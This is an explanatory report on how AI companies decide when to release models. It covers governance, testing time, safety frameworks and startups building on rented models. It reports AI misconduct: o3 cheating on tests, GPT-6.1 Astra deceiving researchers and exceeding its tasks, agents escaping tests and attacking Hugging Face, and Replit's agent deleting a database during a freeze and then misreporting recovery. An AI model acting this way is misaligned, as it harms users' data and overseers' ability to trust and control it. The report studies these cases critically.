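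Whether founder control makes launches safer depends mostly on what other checks exist. It does the least damage where an independent body can dismiss the chief executive and does not rely on the chief executive for information. Anthropic meets the first condition, provided that the trust fills its seats and employees do not side with the founders against it. OpenAI's committee can halt a release without dismissing anyone, but it also relies on company leaders for information. At xAI, safety depends more on Musk's judgment than on any such check. Weak founder control would not solve the problem, because a chief executive who answers to impatient investors may launch early to keep the job.

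### What staff can do

Employees have no veto, but they usually know about a problem first, and some have changed a company's policy by objecting. According to Saunders, the initial draft of OpenAI's first safety framework did not specify whether the company would release a system it knew was in the highest risk category, "Critical". A senior executive asked, in effect, whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing systems in the top two categories unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted that commitment.

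Employees find it harder to object when they could lose their jobs and a lot of money. Saunders writes that OpenAI gave departing employees agreements that threatened to take away their vested shares, worth millions of dollars in some cases, if they said anything negative about the company. It kept the terms secret from current employees. In Saunders's view, this meant that OpenAI could fire a dissenter on the safety advisory group and then pressure that person not to speak, even to the government. OpenAI moved to undo the agreements after they became public. Twelve former employees alleged in a 2025 brief in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew about the agreements.

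California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some whistleblowers protection. It bars developers of the most capable models from punishing covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models might not qualify. The danger must also threaten dozens of deaths or at least a billion dollars in damage. An employee worried that a chatbot is harming lonely teenagers would have to look to other laws.

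An employee can also resign and say why. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and posted a thread saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned that autumn.

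*I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software developer's blog (paddo, 2026), reports that the thread had 169 million views within days. Dario Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. As paddo observes, the two men differed less over the facts than over whether a company that accepts Coxon's description of the danger should go on developing the technology.

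In October Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneer who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, took Coxon's side of that argument in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One argument for leaving is that safety researchers make a company look more careful than it is and their work helps it keep going. Saunders gives a more practical test based on warning signs, such as being denied information, losing access to the people who decide, or seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. He thinks the safest default for someone who sees these signs is to leave.

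His account also contains the best evidence for staying. Many, possibly all, of the people who argued against releasing "Critical" systems later left OpenAI. Madry also lost his post as head of the preparedness team, in circumstances that Saunders calls unclear. Fewer people will be there to object the next time an executive raises the question. A company can also replace a worried researcher with one who worries less, and a researcher can resign only once. Leaving one laboratory does not necessarily mean leaving the race, either. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the company that Coxon later quit.

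Staying makes sense for an employee who can still change a decision, as Saunders and his colleagues did in 2023, but less so for one whom the company keeps on a safety team and ignores. It is difficult for employees to judge which position they are in, because a good salary and valuable shares give them reasons to be optimistic.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page agreement. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia.

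*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that asks each company for four layers of control. The company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the faults it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company acts on them.

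The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company should "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee by then.

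The most useful part of this may be that the auditor reports to the board. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had to rely on Altman's word about safety reviews, and an auditor who reported to a board committee would have given them another source. Such a committee's independence depends on who elects the directors. Anthropic could fill one with directors chosen by the trust, while SpaceX would probably have to use directors elected with Musk's votes.

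Enforcement is weak. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the work, which gives the auditor a reason to stay on good terms with management. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they must follow detailed legal standards and can be sued or lose their licences if they don't. AI auditors have no comparable standards yet. Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work, and the accord does not require a company to delay a launch until they do.

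## Testing before release and the pressure to shorten it

A board committee or an outside auditor can judge a launch only from what the testers found. Those findings depend largely on what the testers look for and how long they have, and the founder usually decides both.

### From a list of users to a decision

The company with the medicine chatbot can start by listing who will use it and what could go wrong, working from a clear description of the product and preferably with a pharmacist. Each entry names a kind of user, a mistake and the likely harm. A parent might give a child's weight in pounds when the chatbot assumes kilograms, and get more than twice the correct dose. A suicidal teenager might ask how many tablets would be fatal. Most such lists fail because they describe the customers the founder hopes for, calm adults with one question each.

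The company then turns the list into tests. For each entry it writes realistic conversations, decides what a safe answer would contain and sets a pass mark. The common mistake is to pick tests that are easy to score. A multiple-choice pharmacy exam gives a percentage score in an afternoon, but it can't show whether the chatbot asks for the child's weight. The company should also set the pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise it can change the measure until the number looks good, as one startup in Winecoff and Watkins' interviews was prepared to do.

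Written tests cover only the problems somebody has thought of, so the company also needs red teaming. The testers get a version close to the one that will launch and are allowed to try to trick it. They might find that the chatbot refuses to name a fatal dose but will supply one for a character in a crime novel. They should log the exact wording of every failure so that engineers can reproduce it. Red teaming often fails because the testers get too little time or an early version that differs from the product customers will use.

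Engineers use the log to add safeguards. They might make the chatbot ask for a child's weight in a stated unit, check every dose against a pharmacist's table and show a crisis line when someone mentions suicide. If they block only the exact phrase in the log, the chatbot will refuse a crime novelist but answer a screenwriter who asks for the same thing in different words. Blocking too much makes the chatbot useless, and people then take their questions to a general chatbot with no dose table.

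The company now has a different product and needs to test it again. It should repeat all the earlier tests, because a filter that catches wrong doses may also remove a warning about mixing two medicines. It also needs new test questions that the engineers have not seen. This round is the easiest to lose because it comes near the end, so every earlier delay reduces the time left for it, and by then everyone believes the problems are fixed.

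The test results then go into a safety report, which large developers usually publish as a "system card" or "model card". It should include the version tested, how long the testers had and which failures remain. A weak report gives only averages, which can hide serious failures. For example, 99.9% of a model's answers could be safe while the unsafe 0.1% were all drug doses for infants.

The founder reads the report and decides whether to launch, launch to fewer people, wait or drop the product. By then the company may have announced a date, booked advertising and promised investors a number of users. The report then has to be alarming enough to outweigh these commitments, which is a much higher standard than the company would have set at the start.

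### What a clean result proves

Suppose the medicine company runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for *p* at the value that would give a clean result only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives a *p* of almost exactly 3/*n*, which is why they call this the *rule of three*.

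If none of 3,000 test conversations produces a dangerous answer, the company can say with 95% confidence that the chatbot's failure rate is at most 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. At a million conversations a day, a 0.1% rate would mean 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

Getting the limit down to one dangerous answer a day would take three million clean test conversations. A pharmacist who needs three minutes to check each one could get through 3,000 in 150 hours, or about four working weeks. Three million would take about 75 years. No founder can get that much certainty from human reviewers, so the company has to choose which questions to test. If it uses all 3,000 conversations to test questions about children's doses, it gets the same 0.1% limit for the questions where a mistake is most likely to kill, but learns nothing about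 the rest.

If the testers find one failure in 3,000, the limit rises to about 0.16%. If the company then fixes that failure, it can't count the other 2,999 results as a clean test, because the fix changed the product.

All this assumes that the checker catches every dangerous answer. If the checker misses half of them, the failure rate could be as high as 0.2% even after 3,000 conversations with no failures found. It also assumes that the conversations are independent. A tester who writes 30 questions and rewords each 100 times has 3,000 conversations but may have learned little more than from 30, and after 30 clean results the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

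The assumption most likely to fail is that customers will behave like the test sample. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 ordinary conversations but once in 50 when the conversation is long and confused. If only 1% of the test conversations are long and confused, the company has about a 40% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 conversations. But frightened people write long, confused messages. If 10% of real conversations are like this, the chatbot will fail in about 0.21% of all conversations, twice the limit the company thought it had established.

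Some users also try repeatedly. If a user gets a forbidden answer once in every 1,000 attempts on average, they have a 95% chance of getting it within 3,000 attempts, which a program can make in an afternoon. A failure rate that sounds low may therefore offer almost no protection against deliberate misuse.

### How safety frameworks tie results to action

A company is supposed to write its safety framework before it has a finished model and a launch date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version tracks abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model is "High" if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. For example, a model reaches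 High in biology if it would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological threat.

Automated tests come first because they are easy to repeat. If the results suggest that a model may be near a threshold, staff can examine it more closely, for instance by giving it to biologists to test. The internal safety advisory group then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

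The thresholds are written as descriptions rather than scores, so someone has to judge whether a set of results amounts to "meaningful help". The company also has to decide what to do when the results are unclear. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High in biology and turned on the matching safeguards, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice in this way. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

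A company could also choose to release a model when it is unsure whether the model is safe. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that a post the company published in early 2025 about its approach to safety tipped it towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that standard, a short test helps anyone who wants to launch, because testers who do less will find less evidence. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI chose caution when in doubt, at least for biological weapons.

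A model that gave dangerous doses to hundreds of children could stay below every threshold in OpenAI's text, because the harm would be too small and not of a kind the thresholds cover. Large developers test for such failures, but they have left themselves much more freedom to decide how to respond to the results.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and set out the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before the required safeguards were in place, Anthropic promised not to train or release more dangerous models until they were, whatever its competitors were doing.

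Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves many of the strictest safeguards into the second category. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals it describes as non-binding. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, what threats result and how well its safeguards address them. Outside experts review these reports in some circumstances.

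One reason Anthropic gave was that its tests had proved less decisive than the 2023 policy assumed. A model could be too capable to call safe even without enough evidence to call it dangerous. Anthropic also said it had hoped its thresholds would prompt governments and competitors to act together, which mostly hadn't happened. Finally, it said one company might be unable to build some of the highest safeguards, such as security that would keep out a determined state, without government help.

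Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stops while careless ones go on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who had been in charge of the policy, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". *Time* reported that the new policy still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

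Chris Painter of the testing organisation METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* that the change showed methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. He liked the emphasis on public reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old thresholds were crude, but they forced a decision on a particular day, which a series of increasingly worrying reports may never do.

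The old promise to pause was also valuable because keeping it would have required a sacrifice. A promise that the company withdraws as the sacrifice approaches did not bind it much in the first place. Employees, customers and legislators who had trusted Anthropic because of that promise had reason to feel misled. In Anthropic's defence, a company that knows it won't keep a promise does better to say so than to quietly redefine its thresholds, and the Risk Reports give outsiders more to criticise than before.

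OpenAI's 2025 framework already contained a similar exception. It lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Under both policies, whether the company would stop depends partly on what its competitors do.

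### Launches that left days for testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of testing and changes. GPT-4o, its next major model, came out on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference.

That July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed the tests for catastrophic risk into one week. According to the *Post*, the company invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to finish them, but admitted that the schedule was tight and not the best way to do it. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

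*The Wall Street Journal* gave a slightly longer figure that September, reporting that safety staff had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to check their results. According to the *Journal*'s sources, a further analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o was more persuasive than OpenAI's rules allowed. OpenAI stood by its published rating of "medium" for persuasiveness, which was low enough for release. If the sources are right, this is the clearest known case of a short test missing something that a longer one would have caught before launch. The harm, if any, was probably small. OpenAI has since dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks.

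Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that staff and outside groups now had days to assess a new model, down from months. Some testers had less than a week to assess o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released later that month. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. Former staff also complained that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

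Most of these people were anonymous, and some had left the company on bad terms. But METR, which tested o3 before its release, said publicly that it had done so in a relatively short time and would probably have gotten better performance from the model with more effort. Even in that time, it found that o3 cheated on some tasks to get a higher score.

Some later disputes were about late or missing safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report, which safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called irresponsible and reckless. These researchers work for xAI's competitors, but their own companies usually publish such reports. A missing report does not prove that the company skipped the tests, but it does mean that customers start using the product before they learn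 what the tests found.

By September 2026 OpenAI was releasing models even faster. It launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two more GPT-6 models about two weeks later, and it planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it honestly reported what it had done.

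This is good evidence that a company in a hurry can still act on a bad result, but weaker evidence that the tests are long enough, since it involves faults that the tests found. Comparing a model with the previous one also assumes that the previous one was acceptable.

### Can automated tests replace time?

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had become more efficient and that automated tests had helped it shorten its testing. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

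The rule of three supports part of this reply. A pharmacist would need 75 years to get through three million conversations, but a computer can run them in days and use another model to mark the answers. For a fault that is rare and easy to recognise, an automated test is better than human testing of any length. It can also run again after every change, which makes it easier to keep the second round of testing that deadlines often force teams to cut.

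Automation mostly speeds up checks for problems somebody has already thought of. The tester who said some of GPT-4's abilities emerged after two months was describing a different kind of testing, in which people get to know a system and follow up whatever seems strange. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The automated results had looked good, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Automated tests also don't shorten repairs. A company that finds a serious fault on the fifth day of a seven-day schedule has no time to fix it and test the fix.

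OpenAI's claim that it lost nothing by moving faster could be checked. Outsiders could plant 100 faults in a model, half copied from past incidents and half of a new kind. One team could then test the model for a week with the latest automated tools, and another for three months with older tools and more people. If the first team found as many faults as the second, including the new ones, OpenAI would be right. If it found nearly all the old faults but few of the new ones, the faster testing would have saved time only on problems the company already understood.

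An easier check is for the company to list every serious incident after each launch and ask whether its tests had covered that kind of failure, and whether a longer test would probably have caught it. It would have to count the incidents honestly, and publish how long testers had and which version they used. A falling share of incidents that longer testing would have caught would be good evidence for OpenAI's position. A falling number of incidents would not be enough on its own, because the company might have stopped hearing about them.

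### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework in force when he left, the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). On 3 October 2026 he announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned.

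Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and he thinks its practice of iterative deployment has to end, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He regards some failures as inevitable under this approach, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes his objection that they become more serious as the models become more capable. One of his examples was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He asked readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs, never sleep and lock up hospitals.

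Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working, but said the company was sprinting from one launch to the next and not reaching the level of care he thought necessary. Robinson had helped write the rules, and he thought more rules and new laws would not be enough. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). Jan Leike had likewise said when he left that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

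Robinson's models for a better culture are nuclear power plants and busy airports. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) quotes him asking for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that no single human mistake can cause a disaster.

Redundancy works well when the layers fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss one dangerous action in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if both miss the same actions, the second check adds nothing. Nuclear engineers have spent decades learning which parts of a plant fail together. AI companies often use one language model to monitor another, and two models trained on similar text may well miss the same things. Robinson seems to accept that borrowing from nuclear power won't be enough, because he also called for a new science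 of keeping autonomous agents under control.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. OpenAI's statement addresses the part of Robinson's complaint about agents escaping during tests, but it does not cover whether testers will get more time before a launch, the main thing he thought was missing.

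OpenAI's actions were a better answer than its statement. In the weeks before the essay, besides cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, it had stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman said in September that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace. OpenAI was not ignoring danger, but it took these steps in response to bad test results and to agents that had already escaped, which is close to what Robinson means by trial and error.

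爱范儿 quotes readers unimpressed by the essay who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. That information would be useful, but it doesn't obviously count against Robinson, since a former employee who still held shares would lose money by damaging the company. The more serious limitation is that he describes one company from the inside and can't say from experience whether its competitors take more care.

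### Independent ratings

Two nonprofits have tried to make that comparison. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence on about 35 indicators from public documents and a voluntary company questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. SaferAI, a French organisation, scores only how well a company's published policies match the risk management methods used in other dangerous industries, such as setting a tolerable level of risk in advance.

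| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | D | 18% |

Anthropic and OpenAI score highest on both scales, but both score poorly. SaferAI rated every company's risk management as weak or worse. In July 2025, the institute's panel gave no company higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. SaferAI rates written policy, so a founder could improve a company's score considerably by rewriting one document. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind on that measure, but clearly below it when the institute's experts looked at a wider range of evidence.

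The grades also predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision and the launches of that autumn. Both methods depend heavily on what companies publish, so companies get credit for writing detailed safety reports, but it is much harder for graders to tell how long the testers had. OpenAI's grade rose to a C+ while Robinson was still working on its safety reports, and he left because he thought the company was moving too fast.

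## Safety work in small startups that build on other companies' models

The companies in those ratings employ people who test models full-time. A five-person startup that builds on one of those models has no such staff. The model's developer has done some testing, but on the general model rather than the startup's product, which has its own instructions, connections to other software, and particular customers. The startup's founder may still assume that the testing is already done.

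### Who controls what in a tutoring chatbot

Suppose a five-person startup makes a chatbot that teaches maths to 11- to 14-year-olds and sells it to schools. The developer of the underlying model chose the training data, taught the model to refuse dangerous requests and tested it before release. The developer's terms of use typically forbid some uses outright, such as making weapons or sexual material involving children, and let the developer cut off customers who break them. But the developer may know little about the chatbot beyond the text that passes through its servers.

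The startup controls most of the rest, including the instructions it sends to the model with every conversation. These might tell the model to give a hint before an answer and to stick to maths. Instructions are easy to change, but a model follows them only most of the time, and a bored 13-year-old can spend a whole term looking for ways around them.

The startup also supplies data, such as textbook chapters and worked answers. If a worked answer contains a mistake, the tutor may teach that mistake to every class. The founder also has to decide which pupil records to send to the developer's servers.

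A startup that builds an AI tutor on another company's model also decides which tools and permissions the tutor gets. A calculator is harmless. Access to the school's gradebook would let the tutor see which pupils are struggling, but if the tutor can also edit marks, it could change them by mistake, or a clever pupil could get it to do so. Withholding that permission is safer than instructing the model not to change marks, because the restriction holds even when the model fails to follow instructions.

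The startup is also responsible for age limits, since the model's developer usually can't tell that the person typing is 12. Selling through schools gives the startup fairly reliable ages. If it later puts the tutor in an app store, it may have only the birth date that a child chooses to enter.

Some risks can go untested even when the model's developer and the startup have each tested their own part. For example, a pupil using a maths tutor might get stuck on fractions and write that she is stupid, then write forty messages later that she doesn't want to be here any more. The developer might have tested how the model answers explicit questions about suicide, perhaps mostly in adults' words, while the startup tested how the tutor teaches fractions. The instruction to stick to maths may even make things worse, because the tutor could steer her back to the exercise.

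A model's developer may also release an update that is better on average but responds differently to a startup's instructions. A tutoring app built on the model might then start giving answers away in the middle of term. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) describes a small property company where unannounced changes to suppliers' software often introduced errors into the data. The company stopped using proprietary models because its staff found them hard to inspect when something went wrong.

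Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) write in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* that model developers may lack the data on real users that application builders hold, while application builders may know little about how the developer designed the model. For example, if a startup's AI tutor treated pupils with weak English unfairly, explaining why would probably take both the pupils' work, which the startup has, and the training data, which the model developer has.

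### Is a model just a tool?

One answer to these gaps is that a model is a general tool, like a programming language or a spreadsheet, and whoever puts it to use is responsible for the result. There are good reasons for this view. The startup chose to serve 12-year-olds, wrote the model's instructions and is paid by the schools. The developer cannot test every product its customers might build. If it were responsible for all of them, it might refuse risky fields such as education or accept only large customers, and small startups would be the first to lose access.

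Some executives also pass responsibility on to the user. Five of the 17 people Hopkins and Booth interviewed thought that a company could safely release a model that might be biased, because a person could overrule it or stop using it. Two of them, the chief executive of a machine-learning tools startup and the chief operating officer of a medical diagnostics startup, thought users were already capable enough without extra support. The diagnostics executive called the model's blind spots "low risk" because a bad outcome meant a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 or $60, though Hopkins and Booth point out that the patient might disagree.

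That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Hopkins and Booth cite earlier research in which people who could outperform a model on their own still tended to defer to it. A pupil who uses the tutor because she doesn't understand fractions is even less likely to notice a wrong answer.

The opposing view is that the developer must answer for whatever it alone can see or change. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) quotes a product manager it calls Jack, who complained that even so-called open models don't let him see what biases or values went into them. "There's an information asymmetry that has to be addressed," he said. The comparison with a programming language also fails here, because a programmer can usually trace a fault in a program to a particular line, but a startup can't look inside a rented model to find the reason for a bad answer.

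Each view fits some failures better than others. If the tutor changes a pupil's marks, the startup is mainly at fault, because it gave the tutor that ability. The developer is mainly at fault when the model explains how to make a weapon to anyone who phrases the request in the past tense. The pupil in distress is a problem for both companies, but the startup's founder would do well to act as if the tool view were right, because the startup, not the developer, knows that the users are children.

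### How Replit's agent deleted a customer's database

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. The company is much larger than a team of five, but it also builds on models that other companies trained. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and posting about it.

Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that the agent was to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When he asked what had happened, the agent wrote an apology describing panic and a "catastrophic failure on my part". A model can write such an apology without any reliable record of why it acted, so the text is poor evidence of the cause.

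The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. Fortune says he recovered the data manually. SaaStr, Lemkin's own site, later attributed the bad advice to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups.

On 20 July Amjad Masad, Replit's co-founder and chief executive, replied publicly that an agent working in development had deleted data from a production database (the live one, which customers' software depends on), and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He did not blame the model or the customer. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem to establish what had happened.

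Masad's main remedy was to automatically give the agent a database separate from the live one when it experimented with new code. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which customers can plan with the agent without it changing anything. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, the separation later became standard for new apps, and developers had to move changes into the live database by hand. Replit's documentation now describes checkpoints that save a project's database along with its code.

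These changes replaced an instruction to the agent with a limit on what it could access. Even an agent that almost always respects a code freeze will break a few over thousands of sessions. A better model would break fewer, but it would have to come from the model's developer. Replit controlled the agent's access, so it could make the remaining failures far less harmful without waiting for a new model.

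Lemkin wrote that his chief technology officer had taught him never to touch the production database, and that this was the first rule even in 2005. Replit had deployed a fast and unpredictable AI agent without this precaution, which careful engineers already took with human colleagues.

Lemkin partly accepted the tool view. He wrote that Replit was "a tool, with flaws like every tool", but asked how anyone could use it for real work if it ignored orders and deleted databases. He later told Fortune that the changes were important steps, though such products were "not quite there" for many commercial uses. He also said he should have challenged the agent's claim about the lost data. Lemkin is an experienced software entrepreneur and still believed the claim at first, so a product for beginners can't rely on its users to catch such mistakes.

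### What studies of small companies find

Researchers have often asked people in the industry how they try to make AI safe and fair, but have rarely tested whether those methods work. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues review, published up to August 2025, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the studies concern older systems that make predictions, such as whether someone will repay a loan, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI.

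More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give safety work less support than building and launching products. Deng and colleagues find that startups struggle with it more than large technology companies do. People in small firms know they ought to check a model for bias, but the need to survive and move fast leaves them little time for it, and they have no specialist team to do it. The investors and customers whom founders described to Winecoff and Watkins add to that pressure. The review leaves open who in a startup should be responsible for safety and how to sustain that role.

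For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people, mainly about major companies, and found that the most common complaints included a lack of accountability and decision-makers who reacted only to outside pressure. Hopkins and Booth thought these complaints applied less to small firms, which have the advantage that individuals generally have more power to decide, though they have fewer resources. In the tutoring company, an engineer who is worried about a conversation can tell the founder directly.

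A pet-care startup in Hopkins and Booth's study could not afford to train a model several times and pick the best version, which they describe as common practice at big technology companies. Each retraining on new data could make performance drop unpredictably, so the company avoided adding varied data until users needed it. This kept the product consistent, but Hopkins and Booth warn that delaying varied data can prolong bias in a product already on the market.

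Developers on three Finnish health-care projects, which had as little time and money as a typical startup, mostly understood responsibility as fixing bugs and meeting deadlines. "It is just a prototype," one said in interviews published in 2020. That excuse is dangerous for a startup, because a minimum viable product is a prototype that customers already use. When asked, the developers could think of ways their systems might harm people, but none had a plan for unexpected behaviour once the system was in use.

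Many small companies write down principles. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, surveyed 225 AI startups in early 2021, almost half of which had fewer than 11 employees. They found that 58% had ethical principles for AI, but many of these had never given anything up to follow them, such as training data or a sale. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarizing the survey, puts that share at 40%. Only 6% of the companies contacted replied, and those with principles may have been more willing to answer, so the true share with principles could well be lower. A later survey presented by Impink (2024), with 376 responses from 4,593 firms, found that almost the same share, 59%, had principles.

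Startups that shared data with large technology firms and had experience of European privacy law were more likely to have taken costly steps. Bessen and colleagues suggest that large firms may pass on their norms to the startups they work with. If so, a model developer's terms could make its customers more careful as well as protect the developer, provided the developer checks whether customers follow them. But large firms may also prefer to work with startups that were already careful.

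The most recent of these surveys, by Smith and colleagues, covers generative AI. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, 80% of them in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About half the respondents were product managers by title, and most of the others worked in product marketing, design or engineering. Just over half of all respondents lived in the United States and about a quarter in Britain. Google funded the research.

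More than three-quarters of survey respondents said they or their teams were unsure what responsible use of generative AI looks like. The most common precaution was protecting private data, which 47% reported. About 30% tested for bias and 14% did red teaming, while 20% took none of the listed precautions. These figures don't show how many products went to market untested, because the survey included people who used generative AI only for everyday work such as writing emails. The answers were also self-reported, and the analysis adjusted for company size but didn't give separate results for startups.

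In the interviews, some product managers, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with safety. One said he trusted his colleagues to have approved the tool before he used it. A startup has no such team, but its founder can wrongly assume that the model developer has already dealt with safety.

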